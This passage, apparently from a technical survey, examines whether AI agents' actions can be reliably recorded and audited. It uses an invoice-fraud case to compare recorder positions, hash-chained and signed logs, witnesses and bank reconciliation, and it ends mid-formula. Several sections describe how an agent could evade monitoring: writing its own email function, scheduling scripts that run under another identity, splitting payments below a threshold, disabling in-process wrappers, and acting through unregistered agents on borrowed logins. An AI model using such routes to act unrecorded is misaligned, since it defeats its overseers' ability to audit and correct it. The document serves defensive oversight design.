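Goujon admits that the AAM/5C test misses any act that an agent causes to run under the identity of a script or a human. The test classifies an act as an agent's by the verified machine identity of whoever initiated it and, as a precaution, also counts acts of unverified origin as agents' acts. The company can close this gap by requiring a record for every transfer from the account, whoever orders it, but its employees' payments must then go through the recorder too. The two transfers would then be recorded, although still wrongly attributed to the clerk.

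Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that avoids its deployer's monitored email tool by writing its own function for sending email. An agent could also save a payment script that a scheduler runs under the scheduler's identity after the agent's session has ended. A recorder in the harness might log that the agent saved a file, but it would not log the payment. A recorder at the payment service would log the payment under the scheduler's name. To connect the file to the payment, the company needs both records, and its list of consequential actions has to include creating anything that can run later.

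If the accounts agent hands the payment to an outside firm's agent, the deployer can record the handoff but usually has no point inside the other firm where it can intercept actions. Kaptein and colleagues note that outside agent services may provide logs but no opportunity to intercept an action, which leaves the customer to check afterwards. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations, but this doesn't give the operator access to another company's systems. The deployer can vouch for the transfer itself only if it has to pass back through a system the deployer controls. For example, the outside agent might be allowed to prepare payments that only the deployer's own service can release.

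Steps that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination. Reading a customer database is routine, and so is sending an email to an outside address, but one followed by the other may be a leak. Schneider shows how a monitor can enforce a ban on sending messages after reading files. The monitor starts in a state that allows both, then moves to a second state once the program reads a file and blocks any sending from then on. To do this, it has to remember what happened earlier. A recorder can leave the interpretation to a later reader, but only if it captures every step, including those that look innocent. Recording only actions above a threshold is therefore risky. If a company recorded only payments above 1,000 euros, an agent could send 9,400 euros as ten payments of 940 and leave no record of them.

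Kaptein and colleagues add a version with two agents at a bank, one advising clients and one trading. Each stays within its permissions, yet information about a pending deal can pass between them when one asks the other for help. Neither agent's log would look unusual on its own, so the bank needs records that cover both.

Mediation misses omissions, even at 100% coverage. An agent that fails to pay an invoice, or notices a suspicious account number and alerts nobody, causes no effect that could pass through a mediation point. Schneider's treatment of availability suggests a partial remedy. A guarantee that nobody waits longer than a set time for a resource is a safety property, whereas a guarantee that nobody waits forever is not. Similarly, a timer outside the agent can produce a record when an invoice reaches its due date unpaid. This works only for duties that somebody has listed in advance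 with a deadline, and the list must come from a source other than the agent, such as the ledger of incoming invoices.

An agent that reads a file of salaries leaves it unchanged but discloses its contents to the model and perhaps to the company that hosts the model. If such reads are on the list of consequential actions, the recorder has to sit where reads pass. Munirathinam built a version of the Recuse Signal for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. It relied on a checkpoint that Kubernetes applies when someone creates, changes or deletes something or opens a connection, but not when someone only reads. An audit log built on that checkpoint would not record the agent reading the salaries.

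A recorder that logs every read can establish that the agent opened the salary file and later wrote a memo, but not whether the file influenced the memo. Schneider shows that no execution monitor can exactly enforce a rule against information flowing from one place to another, because whether it has flowed depends partly on what the program would have done with different data.

### The perimeter and the list

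In each of these cases, the answer depends on which actions the company has listed and on the perimeter, the set of systems, identities and routes its claim covers. An action can bypass the signal if nobody listed its kind or if it takes a route outside the perimeter. The claim is hard to test unless the company states both the list and the perimeter.

Son narrowed such a claim between two versions of *Governed MCP*. The paper's gateway runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system, where the agents' code cannot reach it. The first version claimed "123 paths, 100% mediated". For the revised version, Son listed the paths one by one and found 59, six of which reach system resources without passing through the gateway. Son withdrew the earlier claim, disclosed the six paths and limited the new claim to the interface between the agents' sandbox and the system.

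The ratio of 53/59, or about 90%, does not measure coverage, because it counts routes rather than effects and an agent needs only one open route to avoid the gateway. The count also depends on the list of actions. Son treats several of the 59 routes as harmless because they only read data, but a company that has to record disclosures might classify some of them differently.

Anyone who claims without qualification that an agent cannot act unrecorded must prove much more. The list of actions must include everything a later audit might need. They must know every route by which the agent can cause an effect, including other identities, code that runs later, agents at other companies and people the agent persuades to act for it. Each route must pass through a recorder that works correctly and that the agent cannot influence. All of this must remain true after each new tool, credential and software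 update.

Anderson insists on a small mechanism, which helps make the recorder correct but doesn't show that every execution path goes through it. Goujon's guarantees by construction assume an enforcement point on every path, which an unqualified claim that a signal is non-bypassable would need to prove. Kaptein and colleagues also describe interception as an architectural assumption, not a proven fact, and list its completeness for agents that can modify themselves as an open problem.

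A narrower claim is easier to defend. The company in the invoice case could have its bank accept orders for one account only from the company's payment service, and have that service write a record before it releases any transfer. The company could then claim that since 1 March no transfer has left this account without a prior record, whoever or whatever ordered it, and an auditor could test the claim against the bank's statements. The claim would cover the payment of 9,400 euros but not the earlier change to the supplier's account number, which was made in a different system and was not a transfer.

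## Where the recorder can sit and what each position misses

A company that claims to record every transfer out of an account needs a recorder somewhere between the model and the money. The recorder can sit in the agent's own process, in the harness, in a gateway that handles tool calls, in the operating system, or in the system that receives the action. Hardware that attests which software is running can help others trust the recorder. A recorder captures only what reaches it, so its position determines which actions it records and what each record contains.

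### In the agent's own process

A library inside the agent's program is the easiest recorder to install. It wraps the function that calls a tool. When the agent uses the tool, the wrapper records the tool's name and arguments, runs the original function and records the result. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a variant that takes two added lines of code. This library intercepts the model's response, extracts the tool call, sends it to a separate server for a decision and suspends the agent until the decision arrives.

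The wrapper has the exact arguments of each tool call. It can also record calls to tools whose effects stay in the program's memory, which neither a gateway nor the operating system can detect. It misses every action that bypasses it. Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis does not defend against calls from outside the instrumented program.

An agent that can run code in the same process can disable the wrapper, and so can a developer who drops the two lines in an update. Oswal and Cadeddu call checks in this position the most common in practice and structurally the weakest, partly because the same team maintains both the agent and the check. They still consider such checks sufficient for an agent that has a small, fixed set of actions and deals with no outside parties, as long as no third party will ever need to be convinced of what it did. Only companies that can change the agent's code can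 use these checks.

### In the harness

The harness receives every tool call as text before running it, so it can log both the request and the output. Some coding harnesses also accept a hook, a small program that receives each tool's name and input before the tool runs and can refuse the call. No position offers better evidence of an action's purpose than the harness, because it holds the conversation and can connect a payment to the clerk's request and to what the model wrote just before the call.

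The harness has much less information about what a tool does after it starts. If the agent runs a script, the log contains the command but not the files the script opened, and a background process may keep running after the tool call ends. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tests Oathpost, a control system that Shaw designed, and treats the side effects of a shell command as out of scope once a hook has allowed the command.

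Anyone who can edit the harness's settings can switch off its log. That may be a laptop user, the vendor in an update, or the agent itself if it can write to the settings file. A company that rents a hosted agent usually depends on whatever log the vendor provides. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports no audit trail in 40% of the projects it covers and a tamper-evident one in 5%. In 17%, tools ran directly on the host machine without isolation, which makes it easier for a tool to reach the harness's files.

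### In a gateway or proxy

A gateway is a separate service that receives the harness's tool calls, checks and logs each one, and forwards those that policy allows. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) places one between agents on Kubernetes and the tool servers and other agents they call. The gateway sends a policy engine the agent's and user's identities, the tool, its arguments and session details, then logs the call with the decision. The arguments matter because the command that adds copies of a service also shuts the service down if the requested number is zero. If the company cannot change an agent's code, a proxy on the network path can do similar work, although it receives web requests rather than tool calls.

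A gateway misses tools that run as local programs beside the harness and any connection that the agent opens directly. A company can route local tools through the gateway and block direct connections, but this takes extra configuration.

Some information may also never reach the gateway. Shaw replayed 1,540 policy test cases through a wrapper, a hook, a tool gateway and a network proxy. Whenever the hook, gateway or proxy could carry a case to the decision service, the decision and audit record matched the wrapper's. But because of their design, the gateway could not carry 317 cases, the hook 331 and the proxy 367. For instance, an ordinary web request has no field for a delegation chain, the sequence of people and agents through which authority passed.

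The gateway's operator can switch it off, but the agent cannot. The agent can still bypass the gateway if it holds the tool's credential and has another route to the tool. Any company that controls its agents' network or credentials can use a gateway, even for agents it bought from someone else.

### In the operating system

A program must go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A sensor in the kernel can log each of these requests and the process that made it. Scripts and background processes are covered even if the harness no longer tracks them.

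However, the entries give little context for an action. For the invoice payment, the sensor would log that a process connected to the bank's address, but not the amount or the account number. It would also log programs unrelated to the agent. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a way to restore some context. The harness announces each tool call before running it and passes on the model's last response. The system then links the kernel requests that follow to that announcement. This method relies on the harness for the link and on text the model wrote for evidence of purpose.

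Anyone with administrator rights on the machine can remove the sensor, including an agent running with those rights. A deployer has to control the machine to install one, which rules out most hosted agents.

### In the system that receives the action

The bank makes its own record, which neither the agent nor the deployer can switch off. It checks the credential, validates the order, debits the account, assigns a transaction number and later lists the transfer on a statement. Even a payment made by a route nobody at the company had thought of appears on the statement, so the statement is the best evidence that money moved.

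A bank statement contains nothing about the prompt, the policy check or any earlier attempt that a gateway refused. The bank identifies a credential rather than an agent, so giving each agent its own credential helps a company tell which agent made a payment. The company can also have its gateway write the operation ID into the payment's reference field, so that each line on the statement matches one gateway entry.

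Any deployment that acts on outside systems can use those systems' records, but the suppliers of those systems decide what to log, how long to keep it and who can see it. If the agent acts on the company's own database, the database's administrators may be able to turn off the log, and the record is much less independent.

### Hardware that attests the software

Hardware attestation establishes which software is running, but not what that software does. As the machine loads the software, a security chip or a protected mode of the processor computes a short fingerprint of it, called a hash. The hardware signs this fingerprint with a key that never leaves the hardware. The signed message also includes a fresh random number from the verifier, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. The verifier then compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.

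For example, a payment service could accept orders only from a gateway whose fingerprint matches an audited version. If an administrator replaced the gateway with a copy that skips logging, the service would reject the copy's orders.

A matching fingerprint does not show that the software is free of bugs, that it is configured correctly or that nobody has taken control of it since it started. If the model runs at another company, the deployer's hardware cannot attest to it. The machine's owner can decline to use attestation, but cannot forge it without breaking the hardware's security or obtaining its keys. Attestation suits companies that run their own servers or rent cloud machines that support it.

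Oswal and Cadeddu use a related method in software. The platform observes properties that a running program cannot set, such as where it runs and under which service account, and issues a credential that expires within minutes. They caution that this method does not verify what the agent is made of. If someone replaced a component or rewrote a tool description that the model relies on, the agent would still pass every check, and the log would accurately record a compromised agent's actions.

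### Purpose near the model, certainty near the effect

A record made near the model can include the purpose of an action, but the agent has more ways to influence that record. A record made near the effect is harder to influence but may show only that a call arrived. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) quantifies part of this trade-off by listing 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and working out which of them a control in each position would always check.

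| Position of the control | Routes always checked, out of 15 | What the control can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | Content and metadata of each request |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct connections blocked | 3 | Content and metadata of each request |
| Policy engine in the agent's process | 5 | Argument values |
| Harness permission checks | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
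| Operating system kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

These counts come from analysing the designs, and the kernel's 13 is an upper limit. In experiments, Toyoda and colleagues replayed 15 fixed actions, which covered four of the routes, and compared each product's log with that of a separate kernel sensor. Harness checks combined with a gateway covered the seven tool calls and missed the other eight actions. ActPlane, a control in the kernel, missed all seven tool calls and one network action but covered the other seven actions.

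On this small set, the harness checks and ActPlane together would have missed one action in 15. Adding the gateway to the harness checks gave more detail but no more coverage. A company that wants both a record of purpose and broad coverage therefore needs recorders at different depths, with shared identifiers so that an auditor can match their entries. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classify are in the positions with narrower coverage.

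### The 9,400 euros through a gateway

Oswal and Cadeddu trace an email through their system from the request to the final record. The sequence below is theirs, applied to the invoice case with a change at the release step.

1. The second agent's model composes a payment call with the supplier's name, the amount and the account number. The harness sends it to the gateway with an operation id.
2. The gateway establishes which agent is calling from the credential that secures the connection, and ignores any name in the message itself. It also checks whether somebody has revoked the agent's permission to act.
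3. A policy engine compares the call with the company's rules. The amount is below 10,000 euros and the supplier is on the verified list, so the engine allows the payment.
4. The gateway writes a record with the operation id, the agent, the arguments, the result for each rule and the version of the policy. It waits for the storage system to confirm the write.
5. The gateway sends the order to the bank with a credential that the agent never holds.
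6. The bank accepts or refuses the order, and the gateway writes a second record with the reply and the same operation id.

The two designs differ in who sends the order. In Oswal and Cadeddu's trace, the decision returns to the agent, which then proceeds or stops. An agent with its own bank credential could act without requesting a decision. In Goujon's model, the enforcement point forwards the act after verifying that it carries a valid authorisation.

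The company needs the gateway to record each payment before sending it to the bank and again when the bank replies. If the gateway wrote nothing until the reply arrived, a crash in between could leave a payment without a record. If it wrote only the earlier entry, an auditor could not tell a completed payment from one that the bank refused. When the bank's reply gets lost, the company has to ask the bank what happened before retrying, or it may pay twice.

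In the invoice case, all six steps would work and the money would still go to the stranger. The company would have the account number and the rules that allowed the payment, but no record of who altered the supplier's file. A rule about account numbers might have stopped the payment, but only if the number reached the policy engine in the field the rule checks. When a call reaches Oathpost's engine without a destination, the engine marks the rules on destination addresses "not applicable" and allows the call. Shaw notes that the decision record at least shows this gap.

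### What the Aegis measurements show

Nian and colleagues cite Aegis as evidence that checks before execution are practical. Aegis supports 14 agent frameworks in Python, JavaScript and Go. It searches the arguments of each tool call for 22 patterns typical of attacks, applies the company's policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

Yuan and colleagues report that it blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set before they ran. Of 500 benign calls, it wrongly flagged six (1.2%), all database queries with an "or" condition. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. At the median delay, a task with 300 tool calls would take about 2.5 seconds longer.

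The result on attacks is weaker than it looks because the 48 attacks used known techniques, and Aegis works by looking for the patterns of such techniques. Even if the 48 had been a random sample, up to about 6% of such attacks could still succeed, by the rule of three. At the same false-alarm rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 benign calls a day would have about 120 of them wrongly flagged.

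For an audit, the more serious gap is that the test did not measure how many actions could avoid Aegis. Its interceptor runs in the agent's own process, and every call in the test went through it. The researchers also did not report any attempt to suppress or alter the log. Their breakdown of the delay does not include writing the record, and they ran Aegis locally, without a network between the agent and the server. Nian and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the Aegis paper, acknowledge that their evidence comes from their own tools and that they have not demonstrated a complete audit. They also rate Aegis as only partly able to attribute responsibility, because its traces identify the immediate executor and the session but not the whole chain behind them.

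Shaw's measurements include the audit write. On one laptop, the median delay was 39.5 milliseconds for the wrapper, 43.9 for the hook, 54.7 for the proxy and 91.8 for the tool gateway. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 calls for a check that produces a signed record. The system is from Uchibeke's own company. The setups differ too much for a ranking. But even at 91.8 milliseconds each, 300 calls would add less than half a minute, so delay alone is a poor reason to leave payments unrecorded.

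### When the record cannot be written

Eventually the gateway will fail to write a record because the storage is full or a connection has dropped. Designers disagree about what should happen to the unrecorded action.

Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, requires that audit capture not block governance decisions. Components that store entries must handle their own failures without raising an error to the caller. Events wait for export in a queue that holds 1,024 by default, and when it is full, the software drops the oldest event to add a new one. After five failed exports in a row, the software stops trying for 60 seconds.

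At 20 events a second, the queue would fill in about 51 seconds, so a busy system could lose events within a single pause. A burst of trivial events could also push out an important one. The software has to count the events it drops, but an auditor cannot learn from the count what they were. The same draft requires capturing every governance-relevant event, which is impossible during a long storage failure if actions continue.

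Goujon's AAM/5C model does the opposite and rejects an action that it cannot log. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) also fails closed, and lets an action go ahead only if every relevant network, identity, device and data control confirms that it has been applied.

Oswal and Cadeddu also favour this approach but acknowledge its drawback. If the service that authorises actions is unreachable, every agent across the business that depends on it stops. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. During those hours, a company that fails closed loses its agents' work, while one that fails open lets them act unrecorded, possibly at a time an attacker has chosen. Oswal and Cadeddu accept the outages because a control that fails open guarantees nothing when something has gone wrong.

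The gateway can avoid some of the delay without failing open. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that signing each entry before releasing the action makes requests wait for one another. The gateway could instead release the action once the entry is safely stored and sign the entry shortly afterwards. They treat this as a security decision because the entry isn't protected against tampering until it is signed.

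The choice should depend on whether an unrecorded action or a delayed one would do more harm.

| Action | If the recorder fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payments, deletions, changes to access rights, commitments to customers | Refuse, or hold until the recorder works again | Hard to reverse and likely to end in a dispute |
| Searches of public pages, internal drafts | Proceed, raise an alert and count the gap | Little harm, and easy to repeat |
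| Cutting off a computer under attack, urgent safety warnings | Proceed within limits set in advance and keep a local record | Delay may do more damage than a gap in the central log |

The 9,400-euro payment belongs in the first row, and most invoices can wait an hour. Tallam's design allows this wait because it can defer an action as well as permit or deny it. For the last row, Goujon provides a pre-authorised envelope, a limited right to act that stays valid while the central controls are unavailable. If a company lets an action proceed unrecorded, it cannot call the signal non-bypassable for that action.

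Companies also need to check what their software does by default. Oathpost by default lets the action proceed and raises an alert, even for roles whose policy it otherwise enforces. Shaw found that certain unusual inputs made the hook fail before it consulted the decision service. In sessions set to fail closed, the hook refused the call but left no decision record. In the other sessions, it did not stop the call and only incremented a count of gaps.

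A recorder can also stop working without visible signs. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, a component meant to verify log entries reported a ready status for fifty days while verifying nothing. Toyoda and colleagues guard against this in their experiments by first sending an action that the policy must deny. They proceed only if the control refuses it and the refusal appears in the log. A company could run the same test on its payment gateway every morning.

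### Agents that nobody registered

Someone in the accounts department could build an agent at home, give it a colleague's login and let it pay invoices on the bank's website. Even if the company's gateway worked perfectly, it would have no record of the payments. Oswal and Cadeddu explain that identity checks, policy decisions and gateway logs all begin only when the agent takes part, so an agent that never contacts the gateway triggers none of them. Anyone who can call an AI provider's interface can create an agent, so a company cannot rely on its list of approved agents.

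They propose to search for such agents in several places and compare the results. Source code may contain instructions for creating an agent, deployment files and network traffic may show that one is running, and the identity system lists the credentials it has issued. Discrepancies between these sources matter most. Code for an agent that nobody has deployed is harmless for now. A running program that holds a credential but appears in none of the company's code is much more worrying, because it has access and nobody can say what it is. An agent that appears in the code and is running but has no credential of its own may be using a person's.

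Oswal and Cadeddu have built and tested the code scanner, but their running system doesn't use it yet, so they have no results on how many agents it would find. The home-made agent would probably escape all three searches, because its code is on a private computer and its credential belongs to a colleague. The company might notice it only from the bank's records, for example if they show forty invoices approved in a minute under a clerk's login.

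If the bank account accepts only orders from the company's gateway, an agent cannot pay anyone by another route, whichever login it uses and even if nobody has found it. The company would have to impose the same restriction separately on its email, its customer database and every other system where an agent could do harm.

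## Detecting altered, missing and false records

Months may pass before anyone relies on a gateway's record of every payment, and in that time an administrator could edit an entry or delete a whole day of entries. People who ask for a log that "cannot be falsified" usually want one that includes every event and whose entries are unchanged, come from the stated source, and are true. Each of these four properties can fail while the other three hold.

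| Property | How it could fail on its own in the invoice case |
|---|---|
| The entry is unchanged | An administrator corrects a misspelt supplier name in last week's entry |
| It comes from the stated source | The second agent writes an accurate entry under the gateway's name |
| No entry is missing | Every entry is genuine and accurate, but three payments have none |
| What it states is true | The gateway records "account verified" for an account that belongs to a stranger |

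Financial auditors already make part of this distinction. The auditing standard ISA 315, which Zhao (2026) borrows from in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded). Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, says that work on logs has concentrated on alteration. Similarly, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks deployers for tamper-evidence and log protection, which mainly address alteration.

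### A chain of three entries

The usual defence against alteration is a hash chain, which applies the fingerprints used in hardware attestation to log entries. Changing a single digit of an entry produces an unrelated hash, and nobody can feasibly find two entries with the same one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

h₁ = H(0, e₁), h₂ = H(h₁, e₂), h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

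For the payment of 9,400 euros, the chain might look like this. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First agent hands the payment to the second agent | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | Gateway orders 9,400 euros to the account ending 7731 | a41c | 5f09 |
| 3 | Bank accepts the order | 5f09 | c2e7 |

Suppose someone at the company later wants to blame the bank, and changes the account number in entry 2 to the supplier's real one, which ends in 2205. An auditor who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets 91bd instead of the stored 5f09. If the editor has also replaced the stored hash with 91bd, entry 2 passes the check, but entry 3 still contains 5f09 as its previous hash. Replacing it there too changes the hash of entry 3 from c2e7 to 38aa.

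The editor has now recomputed every hash to the end, so the chain is consistent again. The only remaining sign of the edit is that the last hash is 38aa instead of c2e7, and only an auditor who wrote down c2e7 beforehand can notice that. With a hash chain, someone can therefore protect a whole log by protecting one short value, but they have to keep that value where the editor cannot change it.

### Signatures and stolen keys

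The gateway adds a digital signature to each entry using a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An editor without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for the altered entry 2. The signature is also evidence of the entry's source, but it directly identifies only the key. If both agents sign with the same key, an auditor cannot tell which of them wrote an entry. A human approver's signature likewise identifies a key directly and a person only indirectly.

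Anyone who steals the private key can sign new versions of old entries. To limit the damage, the gateway can replace its key every hour. It computes each new key from the old one with a function that nobody can feasibly reverse, then erases the old key. A thief who breaks in at three in the afternoon gets only the current key and cannot compute the one that protected the ten o'clock payment. The auditor can still check older entries with a copy of the first key stored safely elsewhere or, in some designs, with a public key that never changes.

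This protection is called forward integrity. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes its limits: it assumes that the logger is honest until some point of failure, and it covers only the events logged before then. It does not protect against a company that was dishonest from the start and kept a copy of its first key.

Removing the newest entries is easier than editing old ones. If someone deletes entry 3, which records the bank's acceptance of the order, the other two still form a valid chain with valid signatures, and the log looks as if nothing else has happened yet. One remedy is for the gateway to write a closing entry every hour with the number of entries so far, even if there was no activity. Someone could delete the closing entry too, but a reader who expects one each hour will notice that it is missing.

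### Integrity levels and the deployer who re-signs

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on four levels.

| Level | Protection |
|---|---|
| 0: none | People can change entries without detection |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds each one |
| 2: hash-chained | Changing an entry breaks the links after it |
| 3: signed | A third party can verify entries or batches without relying on the original system |

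They put Aegis at level 3 because its records are both chained and signed. However, the scale ranks mechanisms regardless of who controls them. A supplier in a dispute may get less assurance from a level 3 log whose owner holds the signing key than from a level 2 log if the supplier has saved its latest hash every night.

A company also cannot raise the level of its past records. Nian and colleagues note that signing an existing log protects it only from that moment on, because someone may have altered it earlier. If the company in the invoice case starts signing after the supplier complains, the signatures cannot show whether anyone had already altered the records from the preceding weeks.

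Oswal and Cadeddu's system chains its records and signs them with keys that never leave a key-management service, but they acknowledge that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could still rewrite the history and sign it again. In the three-entry example, the operator would change the account number, recompute the hashes and request new signatures, and every check would then pass.

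Only someone who kept a record of the earlier log could tell that the company had rewritten it. The old final hash and its signature are enough, because they show that the company has signed two incompatible histories. If nobody outside the company kept such a record, outsiders cannot distinguish the rewritten log from an honest one.

### Proofs from a Merkle tree

Checking one old entry in a hash chain is slow for an outsider who has stored only a final hash, because they have to follow the links from that entry to the end. Crosby and Wallach estimate that checking a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million events this way takes up to 800 MB of data. Their own design, which arranges the hashes in a tree, needs 3 KB.

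The structure is called a Merkle tree. The logger hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single root hash covers the whole log. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven entries. To prove that the fourth entry is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes:

1. the hash of the third entry;
2. the hash that covers the first and second entries;
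3. the hash that covers the last three entries.

The verifier hashes the fourth entry, combines the result with each of these hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the root. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes (log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9), which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The supplier could verify the entry for its own invoice this way without reading anyone else's.

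A second kind of proof shows that an old version of the log is the beginning of the new one. When the example log grows from four entries to seven, this proof is a single hash covering the last three. A verifier who kept the root of the first four entries combines it with this hash and checks that the result is the new root. If the operator had changed or removed any of the first four entries, it could not supply a hash that produces the new root.

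Certificate Transparency uses these proofs in public logs of the certificates that identify websites to browsers. The logs let a website's owner find out if an authority has issued a certificate to an impostor, but they do not prevent it. Laurie and colleagues intend browsers to eventually refuse any certificate that is not in a log, which would force the authorities to log every certificate. A payment service could likewise refuse any order without a signed receipt from the log. In Certificate Transparency, however, the receipt is only a promise to add the entry within a set time, and a bad certificate could be in use for up to twice that time before anyone can find it.

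These methods work only if somebody asks for the proofs. Crosby and Wallach stress that an operator who knows nobody will check an entry can tamper with it without being caught. In their design, whoever submits an event must immediately send the new signed root to auditors, so that the submitter and the operator cannot later agree to rewrite the event.

### Different histories for different readers

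An operator can also keep two logs, both with valid signatures and proofs. The company might show its auditor one in which the money went to account 7731, and show the supplier another in which it went to account 2205. Laurie and colleagues concede that the audits they describe can fail if a log presents different views to different readers, so readers must treat each log as a trusted third party.

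The supplier and the auditor could discover the deception by comparing the roots they received, but they may never be in contact. Once the two versions differ, the operator has to prevent the two readers from ever comparing roots, because no proof can show that one version continues the other. *Key Transparency Architecture* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF about logs of users' encryption keys, calls such a fork "permanent and easily detectable", though it is easy to detect only for someone who sees both versions.

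Outside parties called witnesses can take over this comparison. Each witness keeps a record of the last root it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness signs it only after checking a proof that the new log begins with the old one. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to prove that a log is append-only, but ruling out split views takes several witnesses and a quorum. The specification *tlog cosignature* has readers check for a quorum of these signatures before they trust a proof that an entry is in the log.

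The size of the quorum affects how easily the operator can get two conflicting roots signed. Suppose readers require signatures from three of the same five witnesses. Two conflicting roots would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness refuses to do. In general, when readers require N signatures out of M, at least 2N − M witnesses must cheat by signing both roots. If readers required only two out of five, the operator could show each version to a different pair and no witness would notice. The operator can also do this if the supplier and the auditor rely on entirely different witnesses.

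Witnesses do not check what the entries contain, so they would sign the root of a log full of invented payments as long as entries had only been added. They also need to be independent of one another. A Transparency.dev post describes a network of 15 witness devices kept by custodians around the world, but one team, TrustFabric, is responsible for all of them, and the post calls for more independent operators.

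### Checking a vendor's log without the vendor

A company that rents an agent from a vendor has the same problem as the supplier, because the vendor keeps the log. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes Brian Kuan's open-source package of the same name, which writes an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals into a hash chain. The customer can recompute the hashes without a key, account or permission from the vendor.

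According to the *halo-record* documentation, a vendor could still delete an embarrassing day's records and rebuild the chain, or never write a record at all. The documentation proposes a witness outside the vendor's control that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. If the vendor deletes Tuesday's records after the witness has stored Tuesday's count, the mismatch is obvious. But if the vendor deletes a record before the witness next stores the count and hash, or never writes it, those values will match the incomplete chain. Storing them more often leaves less time for undetected deletion but doesn't reveal records that were never written.

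Halo-record also stores hashes and redacted summaries instead of the raw arguments of tool calls. This protects personal data, but an auditor in the invoice case could not read the account number from the log alone. The company would have to keep the original order elsewhere so that the auditor could check it against the hash.

Oswal and Cadeddu's customers can export a package of evidence and check it with an independent tool while the vendor's systems are offline. Valid records can still be incomplete, so each export must state the period it covers and whether it includes everything from that period. If the software cannot determine whether the export is complete, it must mark the export as incomplete. They report that they got this wrong at first and later fixed it. A customer who exports regularly also has earlier copies that would expose a vendor who rewrites and re-signs the log.

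### Gaps that a log can reveal

Neither a chain nor a signature reveals that an entry was never written. If the gateway had failed to record the order for 9,400 euros, the bank's acceptance would have linked to the handoff before it, and the chain would still have been valid.

Sequence numbers help reveal missing records if the gateway assigns one to each action before recording it. An auditor who finds numbers 411 and 413 but not 412 then knows that a record is missing. But losing the newest entries leaves no gap, and an action that bypasses the gateway never gets a number.

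Theodoro measured how much these limits matter by deleting entries from logs of recorded agent sessions, then estimating the true number of actions from the numbers on the surviving entries. The estimate included a correction for entries lost from the end of a log. The table gives the share of simulations in which the 95% confidence interval contained the true number.

| What went wrong | Share of intervals that contained the true number |
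|---|---|
| Entries disappeared one at a time, at random | 94% |
| Entries disappeared in blocks of 12 | 0% |
| 5% of actions bypassed the gateway | 0.2% |

A deployer can therefore use numbering to count scattered losses, but a perfect sequence is no evidence that nothing went around the gateway.

Start and end markers help distinguish an approval that never happened from one that went unrecorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that logs may need such markers for each phase, and treat the measurement as an open problem. For example, the gateway could write "approval requested" and later "approved", "refused" or "timed out". A request with no outcome would show that the sequence was interrupted. If every payment must also open an approval step, even just to record that no approval was needed, a payment with neither marker points to a missing record.

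Tallam links a workflow's records through shared identifiers, and claims that an auditor can use them to tell exactly which records are missing. That is plausible when a surviving record refers to a lost one, as when the bank's reply contains the operation id of an order that is not in the log. But if no part of a payment reached the log, no surviving record will refer to it.

### Reconciliation with the bank

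Suppose the bank lists 1,000 payments for March and the agent log contains 997, all validly signed. The signatures prove that the 997 entries are genuine, but not that the log is complete. The auditor has to match entries to payments by operation id. If all 997 match, three payments have no entry.

If an agent made 1,000 payments but the gateway's log has only 997 entries, sequence numbers can help explain the difference. If they run from 1 to 1,000 with three gaps, the gateway handled the three payments but their entries were lost or deleted. If they run from 1 to 997 without a gap, the three payments probably bypassed the gateway, or someone with the signing key renumbered and rebuilt the log.

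Comparing the totals is not enough. If only 995 entries match, five payments have no entry and two entries have no payment, yet the totals still differ by three. Zhao therefore requires reconciliation in both directions. A payment without an entry might be a clerk's manual transfer. An entry without a payment might be an order that the bank refused or did not process until April, or it might be invented. The auditor should also get the statement directly from the bank, because the company could edit a downloaded copy as easily as its own log.

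The missing entries affect whether the company can claim that every agent payment in March went to a verified account. Under Zhao's rules, one authenticated payment to an unverified account contradicts that claim, even if other records are missing. To support it, the company needs evidence that the records cover every payment and that each payment complied. If the 997 recorded payments all complied and nobody can explain the other three, the claim is undecidable, because the missing records could have contradicted it.

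Even a full match covers only one bank account, and Zhao notes that no auditor can rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path.

### Estimating what every log missed

Sometimes there is no reliable total to compare with, for instance when agents change many internal systems and each system's log has gaps. Theodoro borrows a method from the counting of hidden populations, called capture-recapture. In its simplest form, it estimates the total from two logs as

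N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

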